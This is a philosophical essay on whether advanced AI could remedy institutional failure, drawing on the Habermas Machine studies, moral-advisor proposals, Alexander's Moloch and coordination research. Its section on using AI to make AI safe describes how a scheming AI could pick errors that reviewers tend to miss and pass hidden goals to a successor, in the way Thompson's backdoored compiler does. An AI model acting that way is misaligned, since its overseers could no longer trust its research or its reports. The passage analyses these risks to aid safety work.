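The second such problem is schooling. Most people want pupils to learn more, but an AI that adapts lessons to each child might have to collect data on the child's behaviour, progress and friendships. People disagree about whether schools should collect such data and about what teachers are for, so they would have to argue about the method even though they share the goal.

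The third is making better political decisions. Here people don't even agree on the goal, because they mean different things by "better". Somebody first has to say what an AI should optimise, and Rehak says this requires negotiation, "which is, by definition, a political process". To use AI against world hunger, for example, people would have to decide whether it should consider cancelling debts, changing trade treaties, giving away food or sharing technology, and who should pay.

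The AI is therefore supposed to produce the agreement that people need before they can use it. Rehak calls this circular reasoning. Strictly speaking, the objection is to the order of events, which is different from begging the question, or relying on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant.

His objection works well against an ordinary optimisation program, which does nothing until someone has written down a goal, but less well against current language models. Someone can ask a language model for a plan to reduce hunger without defining the goal first, and the model can suggest several definitions, explain who would gain and lose under each, and draft a compromise. Rehak underestimates what such systems can now contribute to a negotiation when he describes them as recombining words statistically, without any understanding or knowledge, and says that AI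 can't help to solve the political questions about hunger.

The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions. The system reads group members' opinions on an issue and drafts a statement that they may all be willing to endorse. The members don't have to agree on a policy before using it.

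But its designers still had to decide what counted as a good statement for the whole group. Suppose five people each score three drafts from 0 to 10.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Carl | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Dina | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Eve | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 30 | 25 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Draft A wins a majority vote, Draft B has the highest total, and Draft C is best for whoever likes the result least. A computer can find all three winners, but choosing which rule the group should use requires some view of what is fair. Researchers tested the second and third rules in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine. The 2024 version uses a form of ranked voting, which would choose Draft A here.

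The rule also affects how honestly people score the drafts. If the highest total wins, Ann can get her favourite, Draft A, by giving Draft B a 3 instead of her honest 7, which lowers its total to 26. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues mention this kind of exaggeration as a weakness of adding up scores.

So the political question has moved from what the group should say to how it should decide. This is progress, because people who can't agree on a decision often accept a way of making it. Rivals who agree on no policy may still agree to hold an election. An accepted procedure can break Rehak's circle in this way, but such a procedure is an institution.

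A procedure also has to keep working after the first decision. Some scholars expect advanced AI to run whole bureaucracies by weighing trade-offs dispassionately. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that optimisation offers no objective way to weigh goals that have no common measure. Its example is the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Officials at every level kept revising both their goals and their methods. An AI could presumably do the same, but the essay replies that we have no general way to measure whether it is balancing its goals well. We have no such measure for human officials either, so this is hardly a reason to think that they are more skilful. It is a better reason to want the people who balance the goals to be answerable to the public.

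Rehak's own example of city planning illustrates the same point. If an AI calculated that a city should ban cars, he says, people would immediately start arguing about the priorities built into its model. They would argue even if the AI were excellent at planning cities, because drivers and cyclists want different things. His charge is weak as a claim about what AI can do, but much stronger as a claim about authority. Even if an AI proposes a good compromise, someone with the right to accept it still has to do so.

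### Advice about right and wrong

Some people hope that AI will correct our moral errors as well as our policies. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that would gather the facts relevant to a moral decision and advise users on what their stated principles required. They modelled it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial, calm and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, but the software's advice would depend on each user's values.

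A man who cares about animals and wants to support his local farmers could ask the advisor what to buy for dinner, and it could compare farms far more thoroughly than he has time to. It might also point out that his two principles conflict, leading him to think about which matters more. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such advice would strengthen people's moral autonomy because it would be based on their own values.

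This is an attractive proposal, but it doesn't do much about the sort of moral error that defenders of AI usually have in mind. If a man despises foreigners, an advisor that respects his values could make him more consistent without making him any better. The designers could restrict the values it accepts or have it correct the user's, but then they would need to decide which values were right, and would need some authority for doing so. (If our moral judgment is poor, it is also awkward that we would have to rely on it to design the correction.)

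In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the case for building machines that do their own moral reasoning and act on it. Supporters say that such machines would prevent harm, earn the public's trust, resist immoral use, reason better than people, and teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of these reasons good enough. A machine can be safe without being moral, like a lawnmower that stops when someone lifts it. The claim about better reasoning relies on disputed views about what good moral reasoning is. They argued that companies should not sell such machines until someone gave better reasons for making them.

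In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that robots and AI systems are entering complicated social situations where they will need moral skills, and that we have strong reasons to keep developing those skills responsibly. They would ask which kind of machine suits which setting and purpose, instead of approving or rejecting all such machines. This seems right for a robot that looks after the elderly, for example, since its makers can't foresee every situation in which a patient refuses medicine. But their argument supports building machines that behave decently in the jobs we give them, which is much less than having them settle our moral disagreements.

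In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels object to treating AI as a moral oracle. They argue that people are still working out what morality requires, so we have no settled answers with which to build or check an oracle. They would rather use AI to improve the social practice of moral argument. They propose a set of AI conversation partners, each trained in a different tradition of wisdom, such as Stoicism or Buddhism, that would question the user and disagree with one another. The user would still have to think, and would hear more good objections than most people hear from their friends.

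Nobody has shown that talking to such partners makes people behave better, and some moral problems shouldn't have to wait until everyone is persuaded. If a machine had convinced a slave owner to free the people he enslaved, they would have been just as free as if he had concluded on his own that slavery was wrong. Their captivity was a harm regardless of anyone's moral education. How people reach a moral view matters more when they must keep living by it, because a man who stops owning slaves only because a machine told him to may start again when the machine is switched off.

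### Testing the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is one attempt to use AI as part of a better way of arguing. It has two main parts, both built on Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated when the results appeared in 2024. One part drafts many possible group statements from the members' written opinions, and the other predicts how each member would rank them. The system then simulates an election and shows the members the winning drafts. They rank these, criticise the winner in writing, and receive revised drafts that take account of the criticism, all without talking to each other.

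Tessler and colleagues tested it on 5,734 adults in Britain, most of whom they recruited through an online research platform. Groups of about five spent around 15 minutes discussing each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including minority views. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional mediator.

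Groups also agreed more after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the average change is roughly equivalent to one person switching sides in every fifth discussion. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

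Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator. But in discussions where the human mediator's statement won, opinions moved closer together much as they did with the machine. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the method may be responsible, rather than anything special about AI. This analysis was exploratory, so we shouldn't rely on it too heavily. If it is right, much of the benefit came from having a mediator consult people privately and then draft a statement for all of them, which institutions could do without a machine.

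The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent after the round of criticism. Some people will think this is fair and others too generous, and the experiment can't show which of them is right.

In April and May 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, which met for an hour a week for three weeks. There was some evidence that participants' opinions shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses and had no power to make decisions, so participants had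 little reason to mislead the machine.

A discussion can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to agreement. In an earlier randomised trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a heated online political conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. That person's partner reported a better conversation, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their mind about policy. The assistant therefore helped only if the problem was their unwillingness to listen to each other rather than the disagreement itself.

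### Larger groups and real decisions

Since then, researchers have mostly asked whether this would succeed outside an experiment. A current language model might be able to read and combine a thousand opinions, which a human mediator can't do. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could check the statement at each stage, which would be easier than checking a single summary of a thousand opinions.

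Whoever assigns the seats in this arrangement could influence the result, much as whoever draws electoral districts can. If each stage simply followed its majority, six people could decide a table's statement, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final one. A group of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, seated in the right places, could therefore outvote the other 784. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than a simple majority vote would, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

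Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator doesn't reduce how much people have to read and write, and explores having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This could include people who would never have time for an assembly, but it might also defeat much of the assembly's purpose, because people would not hear the other side themselves.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. Those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. Participants did not see what the AI would write, so their reluctance might fade with experience. But if the sceptics stay away, a government will find common ground only among people who are comfortable with AI.

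Critics also question the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from a scholar named Volpe, who argues that Habermas didn't think people should steer discussion towards agreement. The system's makers reply in part that a statement can record where a group disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. Such a statement would help a parliament more than a bland one that everyone can sign.

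The machine's makers say they don't know whether people would still deliberate in good faith if the stakes were real, or whether some would learn to manipulate the system by misreporting their views. They also say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to accept or reject, and that parties to a negotiation would first have to agree to use the machine.

People face similar choices about how to consult the public on AI itself. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help shape its technology. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and found that the project rested on several assumptions that its participants shared but rarely stated. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

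### AI as a kind of reform

A citizens' assembly that uses an AI mediator is itself a reform, so if the mediator works, it will be wrong to treat AI and reform as rivals. The Comparison premise is that no alternative does as well as advanced AI, and the alternatives now include institutions that use the AI we already have. A defender of advanced AI therefore has to show that it does better than a health agency with a good AI mediator, not just better than the agency that took 20 years.

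The Failure premise also becomes harder to defend. If modest AI systems can help people reach agreements they couldn't reach before, institutions may be less hopeless than the argument for advanced AI requires. A defender can answer that the Habermas Machine has never settled a real dispute. That is a good answer for now, but it is also a reason not to cite the experiment as evidence that AI can fix politics.

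Citizens' assemblies have helped to settle hard questions without AI. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen members heard from experts and recommended loosening the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Its work helped to produce a proposal to repeal the ban, and 66 percent of voters approved it in a referendum the next year. An AI mediator might have let several thousand people join the discussion, but it could not have replaced the referendum, which gave the proposal its authority.

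Whether AI could have saved the kidney patients much of their 20 years depends on what caused the delay. The Habermas Machine takes seconds to draft a statement that takes a human mediator several minutes. If the consultations took so long because nobody could find wording that all sides would accept, a system like this might have saved years. Faster drafting would have saved very little if patients had already made themselves clear and were waiting for officials to change the rules.

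## Whether the argument is circular

Rehak objects that people would need to agree before an AI could produce agreement for them. This is one of several charges of circularity against the remedy argument. Critics often conflate two such charges. One is that the argument assumes its conclusion. The other is that people could carry out the plan it supports only if they already had what the plan is meant to provide. The second charge can be true even if the first is false, because people can reason correctly towards a plan that they can't carry out.

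### Begging the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates begging the question with an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, which argues that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state because letting everyone say what they think serves the community's interests. The premise restates the conclusion, so only someone who already accepted the conclusion would accept it. Descartes gave a two-step example in which people believe the Bible because it is the word of God, and believe in God because the Bible tells them to. In both cases the conclusions follow from the premises, so the encyclopedia treats begging the question as a fault in how we come to know things rather than in logic.

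Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, offers a more exact test. An argument is circular for a person with certain evidence if that person could be justified in believing the premises only by already being justified in believing the conclusion. In one of his examples, someone sees a player kick a ball between two white posts, infers that the player has scored a goal, and then infers that a football match is taking place. But the kick is a goal only if there is a match, and the players might be rehearsing a film, so the spectator had to assume there was a match to believe there was a goal. By contrast, someone who turns on a radio and hears a commentator announce a goal can sensibly infer that there is a match.

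The four premises of the remedy argument pass this test. We can know that malaria does grave harm without an opinion about AI. We can predict that climate talks will fail from how earlier talks went. Someone could accept the Efficacy premise and still oppose building AI, because they expect it to cure ageing and then do something terrible. The Comparison premise is closest to the conclusion, since only the principle that we should take the best means separates the two. But people can estimate the costs and risks of AI and reform without already knowing which is better. So the standard form of the argument does not beg the question.

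A person can still make the argument in a circular way. An investor does so if he believes reform is hopeless only because he has already decided that AI is the answer, even though a disappointed climate negotiator could make the same argument honestly.

A definition can also hide circularity. The encyclopedia's example is the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, which won't persuade anyone who thinks executions are justified killings. The word "superintelligence" can cause the same problem. If it means a system that far exceeds people at intellectual work, whether it would stop wars is an open question. If it means a system that can solve whatever we can't, it would stop wars by definition, but we don't know whether any laboratory is building one. Likewise, an "aligned" superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, by definition won't turn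 against us, but we still have to ask whether we would get one.

### When the cure needs the capacity it restores

A man whose hands shake badly might live alone and have to inject himself with the drug that would stop the shaking. His doctor may be right that the tremor is serious, that nothing else helps and that the drug works, but the drug is no use to him if he needs steady hands to inject it.

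According to the prerequisite objection, AI has the same problem, because building it safely requires the capacity whose absence was the reason for building it. The objection applies only when solving the original problem and building AI safely require the same capacity. It doesn't apply to curing cancer, which requires knowing more about cells, because nobody needs that knowledge to build a safe AI. It may apply to climate change, since stopping it requires us to hold one another to agreements, and we may need the same ability to stop AI developers from cutting corners.

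A little notation makes the dispute clearer. Let c be the capacity a society has, r the capacity it needs for reform, and s the capacity it needs to build advanced AI safely. The Failure premise implies that c is less than r. Building AI safely requires c to be at least s. When the missing capacity is the same for both, the remedy argument therefore works only if

s ≤ c < r.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the inequality implies that a defender of AI has to believe our institutions are too weak for reform and yet strong enough for safe AI. Evidence that institutions are hopeless supports the first claim but undermines the second. If governments can never agree on anything, they can't agree on how to make AI safe either.

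Critics also have to show that reform and safe AI need the same amount of cooperation. They often point out only that both need some. Safe AI might need less, just as the man with the tremor might manage an automatic injector that he only has to press against his thigh.

### Alexander's gardener

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the best-known argument of this kind about coordination in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He borrows Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and uses the name for competition that makes people destroy things they all value. Goedecke, in *Help peer*, calls the essay one of the most influential pieces of writing this century for AI researchers.

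Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen might hate this system and still keep it going, because each expects the others to enforce it. He then lists fourteen real cases he thinks are similar, including arms races, fish farms that pollute the lake they share, corporate subsidies and scientists who keep using poor statistics because better ones would produce duller results.

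His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a hard enough competition, people who sacrifice some other value for an advantage beat those who won't, so in the end everybody makes the sacrifice.
2. Four things have limited the damage so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Technology will weaken the first three.
3. Coordination depends on institutions, but their members compete for jobs and votes, and the institutions compete with one another, so they fall into the same traps.
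4. Only a power without competitors can end the competition for good.
5. A superintelligence could be such a power, and it could share human values.
6. So we should try to build one that does.

Much of the pessimism comes from the second premise. Alexander compares our age to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have plenty to eat until others arrive. A coffee plantation has to pay its workers enough to keep them, but only until someone invents a robot that picks coffee. He doesn't think a wise country could save itself by banning dangerous technology, because less scrupulous countries would outcompete it. He therefore wants to "install a Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligence that protects what people value and lets nothing compete with it.

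Alexander expects people to build a superintelligence soon whatever he says, and hopes it will be on our side, so his argument differs slightly from the remedy argument. Someone who only wants to make an inevitable superintelligence safer doesn't need to show that reform has failed, but anyone who cites the essay as a reason to build one does, and the first premise makes that difficult.

An AI developer can sacrifice careful testing for speed. If hard competition always destroys values that can be sacrificed in this way, it will destroy careful testing too, and the winner will probably be whichever developer tested least. The first and third premises are therefore evidence against the fifth, because they make it less likely that the gardener will be good.

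Alexander knows that the machine might pursue some worthless goal and destroy everything else. He also thinks that several superintelligences arriving together would be a disaster, and hopes that the first will improve itself too quickly for the others to catch up. That would explain how the competition could end with one winner, but not why the winner would share our values, because its makers have to give it those values while they are still competing.

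There may not be a single winner either. Goedecke points out that the hardware needed to train a model can run thousands of copies of it, and he argues that these copies will face traps too because defecting is "a matter of incentives, not intelligence". The copies will bargain and compete if they have their own aims, and otherwise they will serve the people who instruct them, who already compete. He thinks the copies could escape these traps if they all regarded themselves as one being, but he doubts that current research is heading that way. If he is right, we could build superintelligence and still have Moloch. His doubt is reasonable, though copies of one model have far more in common than any two human rivals, and developers could try harder to make them cooperate.

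### Cows, fish and the ozone layer

Many readers have thought Alexander too gloomy. According to an online discussion of *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), scientists have cooperated to challenge bad statistics, and most governments pay only modest corporate subsidies. *Moloch*, a reply by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, adds that competition for one thing doesn't have to destroy everything else we value.

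The most detailed reply is Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, which claims that cooperation becomes much easier if we assume that people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. In the country of electric shocks, somebody would tell their family that the system was absurd, and the family would tell their friends instead of killing them. This is a little too optimistic, since real dictatorships have survived even when families criticized them in private, although Nintil makes an exception for regimes like North Korea that control what people know.

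Nintil also stresses that people usually meet their rivals again. In the earlier example, if all ten countries cut their emissions, each gains 7 units per round. A country that cheats gains 9 units in that round, because it benefits from the other nine cuts without making its own. If the others respond by never cutting again, it gains nothing afterwards. If d is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, keeping the agreement is worth 7/(1 − d) units on average, which is more than 9 whenever d is above 2/9, or about 22 percent. Above that threshold, even purely selfish countries could keep the agreement, as long as they believed that cheating would end the others' cuts.

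The threat of punishment in later rounds helps with fishing and trade, but it helps least with a race to build a gardener. A developer whose machine could permanently suppress all its rivals would face no later rounds. This race, which Alexander wants us to use as the way out, may be closer to a one-round game than any other trap in his essay. Developers release many weaker systems along the way and can punish one another while they do, but the threat weakens as the end of the race approaches.

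The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who were thought to be in such traps. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined rule-breakers kept half of the money. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best places to fish. After more than ten years of trial and error, they began drawing lots for places each September and moving along one place every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to spot, because the person whose turn it was would already be there.

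Ostrom found that lasting arrangements made it clear who could use the resource, let the users help write the rules, relied on monitors who answered to the users, and began with small penalties. The villagers and fishermen were inside the traps they ended, which is strong evidence against the idea that only an outsider can end one. But she also described fisheries that failed, and her cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on what they were sharing. Some of their solutions, such as having each fisherman move along one place every day, can't be applied to nuclear powers.

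The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can do something similar without a world government. Since 1987 every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty covers. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen.

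However, Montreal was an easy case. A few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official American estimates that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. In the ten-country example, this is like a cut costing less than the 1 unit that each country gains from its own cut, and a country in that position is hardly in a trap. So Montreal refutes the claim that rival countries can never solve a shared problem, but we can learn much less from it about climate change, where the costs are higher and the benefits more widely spread.

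A defender of AI can argue that if agreements are easier when fewer parties have to make them, an agreement on building AI safely might be easier than all the reforms it would replace, because only a handful of companies can build the most advanced systems. If each party has a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 percent for three parties, 35 percent for ten, and almost zero for 190. A safe gardener might need only one agreement on one subject for a few years, while doing without a gardener would require lasting agreements about fish, carbon, weapons and taxes among nearly everybody.

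I think this is the best answer to the prerequisite objection on coordination, and it may make s smaller than r. But a company can hide how carelessly it trains a model more easily than a villager can hide a cow, and the reward for cheating could be control of everything. The heads of some AI companies called in 2026 for a slower pace, but calling for restraint is easier than exercising it. Even a successful agreement would weaken the argument somewhat, because if people can restrain themselves in such a tempting race, the third premise was too strong. Perhaps, though, fear of extinction would lead people to restrain themselves when the threat of overfishing doesn't.

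### Moral improvement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the missing capacity is moral. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality developed in small groups whose members could do only limited harm. We care most about people close to us and about the near future, and we feel little responsibility for harm we cause together with millions of others. These habits were less dangerous before nuclear weapons and climate change. Persson and Savulescu think moral education works too slowly, so they want scientists to look for drugs or other biomedical means of making people more altruistic and just. They don't claim that any good enough treatment exists yet.

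This raises a bootstrapping problem, because the scientists who would develop the treatment, the officials who would approve it and the people who would take it all have the moral faults it is meant to cure. In a 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu observed that those who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it, and concluded that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. But compulsion would make the problem worse, because it requires a government good enough to be trusted to alter its citizens' characters.

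They answer, roughly, that the problem affects every kind of moral improvement, and that people have improved anyway. Imperfect parents and teachers have sometimes raised children who were better than they were. People also differ in how good they are, and most can recognise some of their own faults.

This works well if our trouble is weakness of will. Morozov's timed safe, described earlier, works because he needs willpower only when he locks his phone away. A country could similarly approve a limit on its emissions in a calm year and let an AI system enforce it in an election year. It would need some virtue to do this, but less than to resist temptation every year, so s would be smaller than r.

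The argument works less well if we are mistaken about what is right. Suppose the merchants of an eighteenth-century slave-trading port had built an AI moral adviser. They would have trained it on the sermons, laws and newspapers of their time and checked its answers with respectable people. If it had condemned the slave trade, they would have concluded that it was faulty and corrected it. They would have had no way to tell moral insight from a malfunction. We may well be in the same position on some question now, without knowing which.

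Yet people who grew up in slave-trading countries did come to oppose slavery. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its empire under an act of 1833. The campaigners appealed to beliefs their neighbours already held, such as that cruelty is wrong, and published the testimony of people who had been enslaved. An adviser that pointed out inconsistencies and made such testimony hard to ignore might have helped them succeed sooner, because people could listen to an argument against slavery before they agreed that it was wrong.

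They could also argue about each step and change their minds, just as pupils can reject what their teachers tell them. Alexander's gardener would not allow this if its makers gave it fixed values and permanent power, and their mistakes would then last for ever. Whether the argument for a moral remedy is circular therefore depends on how much power the machine will have. A fairly decent team could build a useful adviser, but the makers of a ruler that nobody could remove would have to be close to morally perfect. AI does reduce the number of people who have to be good, since a small team could design the machine whereas billions would have to take a drug, but this also gives everyone else a reason to worry about the team.

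### Using AI to make AI safe

Some researchers now apply the remedy argument to the dangers of AI itself. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and many of them fear that humans will not finish this work in time. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand AI safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, says the companies fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

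The prerequisite objection is that if we don't know how to make an AI we can trust, we have little reason to trust an AI to tell us how.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), takes this seriously and still thinks "we have a real shot". His intermediate goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". This AI would have to do good research without sabotaging it, but it would not have to be superintelligent, and no one would have to trust it to run the world. It could then help to align a more capable successor. If this works, s is well below the level needed to align a superintelligence directly.

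Carlsmith sees several ways it could fail. People might be unable to judge the AI's research, the AI might be scheming (secretly working towards goals of its own), or the developers might not allow enough time, computing power or effort. He recommends starting with empirical research, because people can check it more easily. If an AI claims that a new training method makes a model lie less often, other researchers can repeat the experiment. But they can only think hard about a philosophical argument that a future superintelligence would be safe, and they may all make the same mistake.

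A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that progress in making AI more capable is always easier to measure than progress in aligning it. Gains in capability eventually appear in revenue or in the world's production of chips and electricity, while only fallible people can judge whether an AI is aligned. People can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but they may not survive a failure of alignment. The reader concluded that AI might be better at automating capability research however hard anyone worked on alignment. I think this overstates the difference, because companies also learn from their customers when a model lies or disobeys, though customers can complain only about the failures they notice.

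Scheming matters so much because human reviewers who are good enough to check an honest AI's work may be useless if the AI is trying to deceive them. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 research findings, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong findings and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the right ones. They accept 855 right findings and 20 wrong ones, so about 2 percent of what they accept is wrong. Now suppose the AI can predict what the reviewers tend to miss and chooses its errors accordingly, so that they catch only 10 percent. They then accept 90 wrong findings, which are nearly 10 percent of everything they accept and which the AI chose to get past them.

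*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) questions a plan in which developers would build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and would confirm that the agents were not scheming. Confirming this is itself alignment research, and people would have to do it before they had an AI they could rely on. This work can't be skipped, but it is a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence, so the plan isn't circular. An agent that passed could still do poor work. The paper defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden goal, which excludes isolated faults such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. An agent with that fault might produce safety research that looked convincing but was wrong.

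Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and many compilers are written in the language they translate. Programmers routinely escape the apparent circle by writing a small, crude compiler by other means and using it to build a better one, a method they call bootstrapping.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how it can go wrong in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a login program. When it compiles a new compiler, it inserts the same malicious code there. A programmer could then read every line of the new compiler's source code, find nothing wrong and still produce a corrupt compiler. A scheming AI that helped to train its successor might pass on its goals in a similar way.

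Programmers have since found a defence: they build the compiler a second time with the help of an unrelated one and check that the results match exactly. Developers could similarly ask unrelated AI systems to repeat one another's safety research. But two systems' papers on the same question will never match exactly, even if both are honest, and AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may be less independent than two compilers. The comparison gives some support to both sides, because it shows that people can use a less capable tool to build a trustworthy one, provided that the less capable tool is itself trustworthy or they have an independent way to detect when it isn't.

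Using AI to make AI safe also requires time. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for using advanced AI to strengthen safety progress, risk evaluation, and the ability to restrain the development of more capable systems. He hopes for a period in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but not yet able to overpower us. The length of that period depends partly on how fast companies choose to move through it. The plan therefore needs some of the restraint that was already scarce in the case of coordination, although AI might help there too, for example by checking whether developers were keeping an agreement.

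### Gaining the missing capacity in steps

The man with the tremor might be able to take a small dose as a pill. If that steadied his hands enough, he could inject the full dose without help. Whether a society could escape the circle in the same way depends on how much of the missing capacity the remedy requires, and whether weaker tools could supply that capacity gradually.

Suppose we could score a society's ability to make and keep agreements from 0 to 100, and it starts at 20. Reform requires 60 and building superintelligence safely requires 50, so the society can do neither. Using a simple AI mediator well requires only 15, and it raises the score to 35. That is enough to use a system for monitoring agreements, which requires 30 and raises the score to 55. The society can now build superintelligence safely but still can't carry out the reform, so the remedy argument works.

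Small changes to these numbers make a large difference. If the monitoring system had needed 40, the society would have been stuck at 35 until ordinary reform supplied the other 5, and only then could AI have helped any further. If superintelligence had needed 70, the society would have become capable of reform before it could build superintelligence safely, and would no longer have needed it for this purpose.

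Even in the favourable case, the argument works only between 50 and 60. One more tool that added 5 would bring the reform within reach. Defenders who rely on gradual progress therefore have to explain why we should stop there and build superintelligence instead of taking another small step. They could argue that the next step would take decades or that no such tool exists. But they need some such reason, because every step that makes superintelligence safer to build also weakens the claim that our institutions can't manage without it.

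## Whether the argument makes its own premises true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it is about to. Each customer reasons that the bank is going under and queues to withdraw their money. The customers aren't begging the question, since anyone could see the queue and draw the same conclusion, but their withdrawals make that conclusion true by closing time.

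A premise is self-fulfilling if people make it true, or closer to true, by acting on the argument that contains it. The remedy argument may have several such premises. If people give up on institutions because they expect AI to do the job, the institutions will probably do worse. If companies build AI because they expect others to build it anyway, they give those others one more competitor to keep up with.

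Critics often mix this charge with the complaint that the argument is self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to check what Amodei says, but it doesn't show whether he is right. The essay Karpf was answering called for AI companies to slow down. Critics say a developer wants revenue when he argues for building faster, and wants to protect his lead when he argues for slowing down. They may be right about his motives in either case without having tested his argument.

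Critics also complain that the argument is self-sealing, meaning that its supporters count every outcome in its favour. If an AI tutor raises test scores, they say we should build better ones, and they say the same if it doesn't, because the AI wasn't capable enough. Someone who reasons like this has stopped learning from evidence. But a belief can be true even if no evidence would change the believer's mind, so this is a fault in the believer and doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

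Only the charge that the argument is self-fulfilling bears on whether its premises are true. That charge doesn't help critics who hope to refute the argument, because a self-fulfilling argument makes its premises truer. It does affect who can fairly cite them. When a rumour starts a bank run, the bank really does fail, but the man who started the rumour can't fairly say that there is nothing he can do about it, as a customer near the back of the queue can.

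### The kidnapper's argument

In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of such cuts say that talented people produce more when they keep more of their pay, and that this makes the poor better off. Without disputing these claims, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) asked in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* how the argument would sound if a talented rich person made it to a poor one.

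He showed why the speaker matters with an argument about a kidnapping:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

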